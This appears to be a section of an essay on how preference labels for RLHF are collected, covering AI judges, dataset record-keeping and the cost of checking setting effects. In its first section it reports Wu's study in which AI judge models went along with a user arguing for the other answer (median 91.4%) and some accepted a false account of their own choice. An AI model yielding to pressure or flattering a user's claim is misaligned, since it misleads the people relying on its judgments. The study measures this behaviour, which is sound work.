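### Replacing annotators with AI judges

An AI judge's judgments also depend on its setting, mainly the prompt, although fatigue and pay don't affect them and a developer can show the judge every pair in both orders. Wu tested how firmly fifteen models from eight providers held to their choices. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its decisions. Wu then calmly and falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. In a separate condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer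 was much better and that the model should reconsider.

| What Wu did after the model's choice | How often models went along with it |
|---|---|
| Calmly named the wrong answer as its choice | At most 1.5% in nine models, and 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| Argued for the other answer | A median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

The second row leaves out two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.

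The models could see their earlier explanations, so many may have caught the false statement by rereading them. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a choice, with no explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six performed almost perfectly in both tests. The paper's abstract mentions only the rise to over 50%, which makes the weakness sound more common than it was.

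The result for social pressure is striking, and it suggests keeping the developer's own opinion out of the prompt. But developers who use AI judges normally record the first choice and don't argue with it, and the test doesn't show that those first choices were wrong. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

AI judges can also inherit biases from the people whose data trained them. Eckman and colleagues list tendencies to agree, to give socially desirable answers and to prefer the first option. Split-ballot experiments are much easier to run on an AI judge than on people, because the developer can give the same model every version of the prompt without one affecting the next. But the developer still needs human labels to check whether the judge's choices match what people want, and the interface used to collect those labels can influence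 them too.

I think AI judges are most useful here for finding the pairs where changing the wording or order affects the judgment, so that developers can spend human time on those.

### What a dataset would have to record

Outsiders can't check for setting effects if developers don't say how they collected their labels. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. The paper treats RLHF as a survey, because RLHF collects and combines people's judgments, and as content moderation, because RLHF determines what a model may say. It focuses on how developers choose and instruct annotators.

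D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current RLHF practices fall short of established survey standards for defining what a question measures and whose views the answers represent, and for combining and interpreting those answers. RLHF also acts as content moderation, but it embeds its rules so deeply in the model that outsiders struggle to examine them. The researchers find current disclosure insufficient for judging how well deployed systems reflect different people's values. Their evidence comes only from OpenAI's public documents, and the company may keep better records internally.

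Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but identify annotators less reliably, and usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what annotators had seen before. A developer would need to keep these records to study the effects described in the earlier sections.

| For each label | For the dataset as a whole |
|---|---|
| A code for the annotator, team and vendor | Screenshots of every version of the page |
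| The version of the page and guidelines | The full guidelines, examples and test questions |
| The position of each answer | How the developer recruited, trained and screened annotators |
| The original response, including ties and grades | Rules for excluding or merging labels |
| Any hint or suggested label on the screen | The pay rule, bonuses and time limits |
| The time spent, the device and the preceding items | What annotators knew about the purpose |

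Keeping the original responses also helps catch processing mistakes. Wu cites a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the error only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Publishing everything would be harder because timing and device records raise privacy concerns and, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. But a developer could publish the screenshots, wording and rules without revealing anything about individuals.

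Since 2014, polling firms in a transparency initiative run by the American Association for Public Opinion Research have disclosed the wording and order of their questions, how they recruit respondents and how they weight the results. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that these firms' polls have been more accurate than those of other firms. This may be because careful firms are more willing to show their methods, rather than because disclosure improves accuracy.

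### The objection of cost

Labels are expensive and delivery schedules are tight, so developers could object to the cost of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would be costly, but argue that a small set of repeated items or a few targeted tests can still be informative.

The experiment with 8,300 labels would take about 550 hours at four minutes per pair. If a vendor charged $50 an hour, it would cost about $28,000, which is less than 6% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract. Detecting a ten-point shift would require less than a tenth as many labels.

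Most of that money needn't be an extra expense, because the labels can still be used for training. A developer who already buys several labels per pair can divide the annotators between two pages. One who buys a single label per pair can randomly assign each pair to a page, which makes the comparison slightly less precise but requires no duplicate labels. The extra expense is then mainly building the second page and analysing the results. The first weeks of a contract are a good time for this, because teams already use them for calibration and expect to discard more of the early data.

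Measuring how the shift affects a trained model takes more computation. The developer has to train a reward model several times on each page's labels, because even runs on identical labels give somewhat different results. Wu used three to five runs per condition, with models small enough to make this practical, but larger models may respond to a shift differently.
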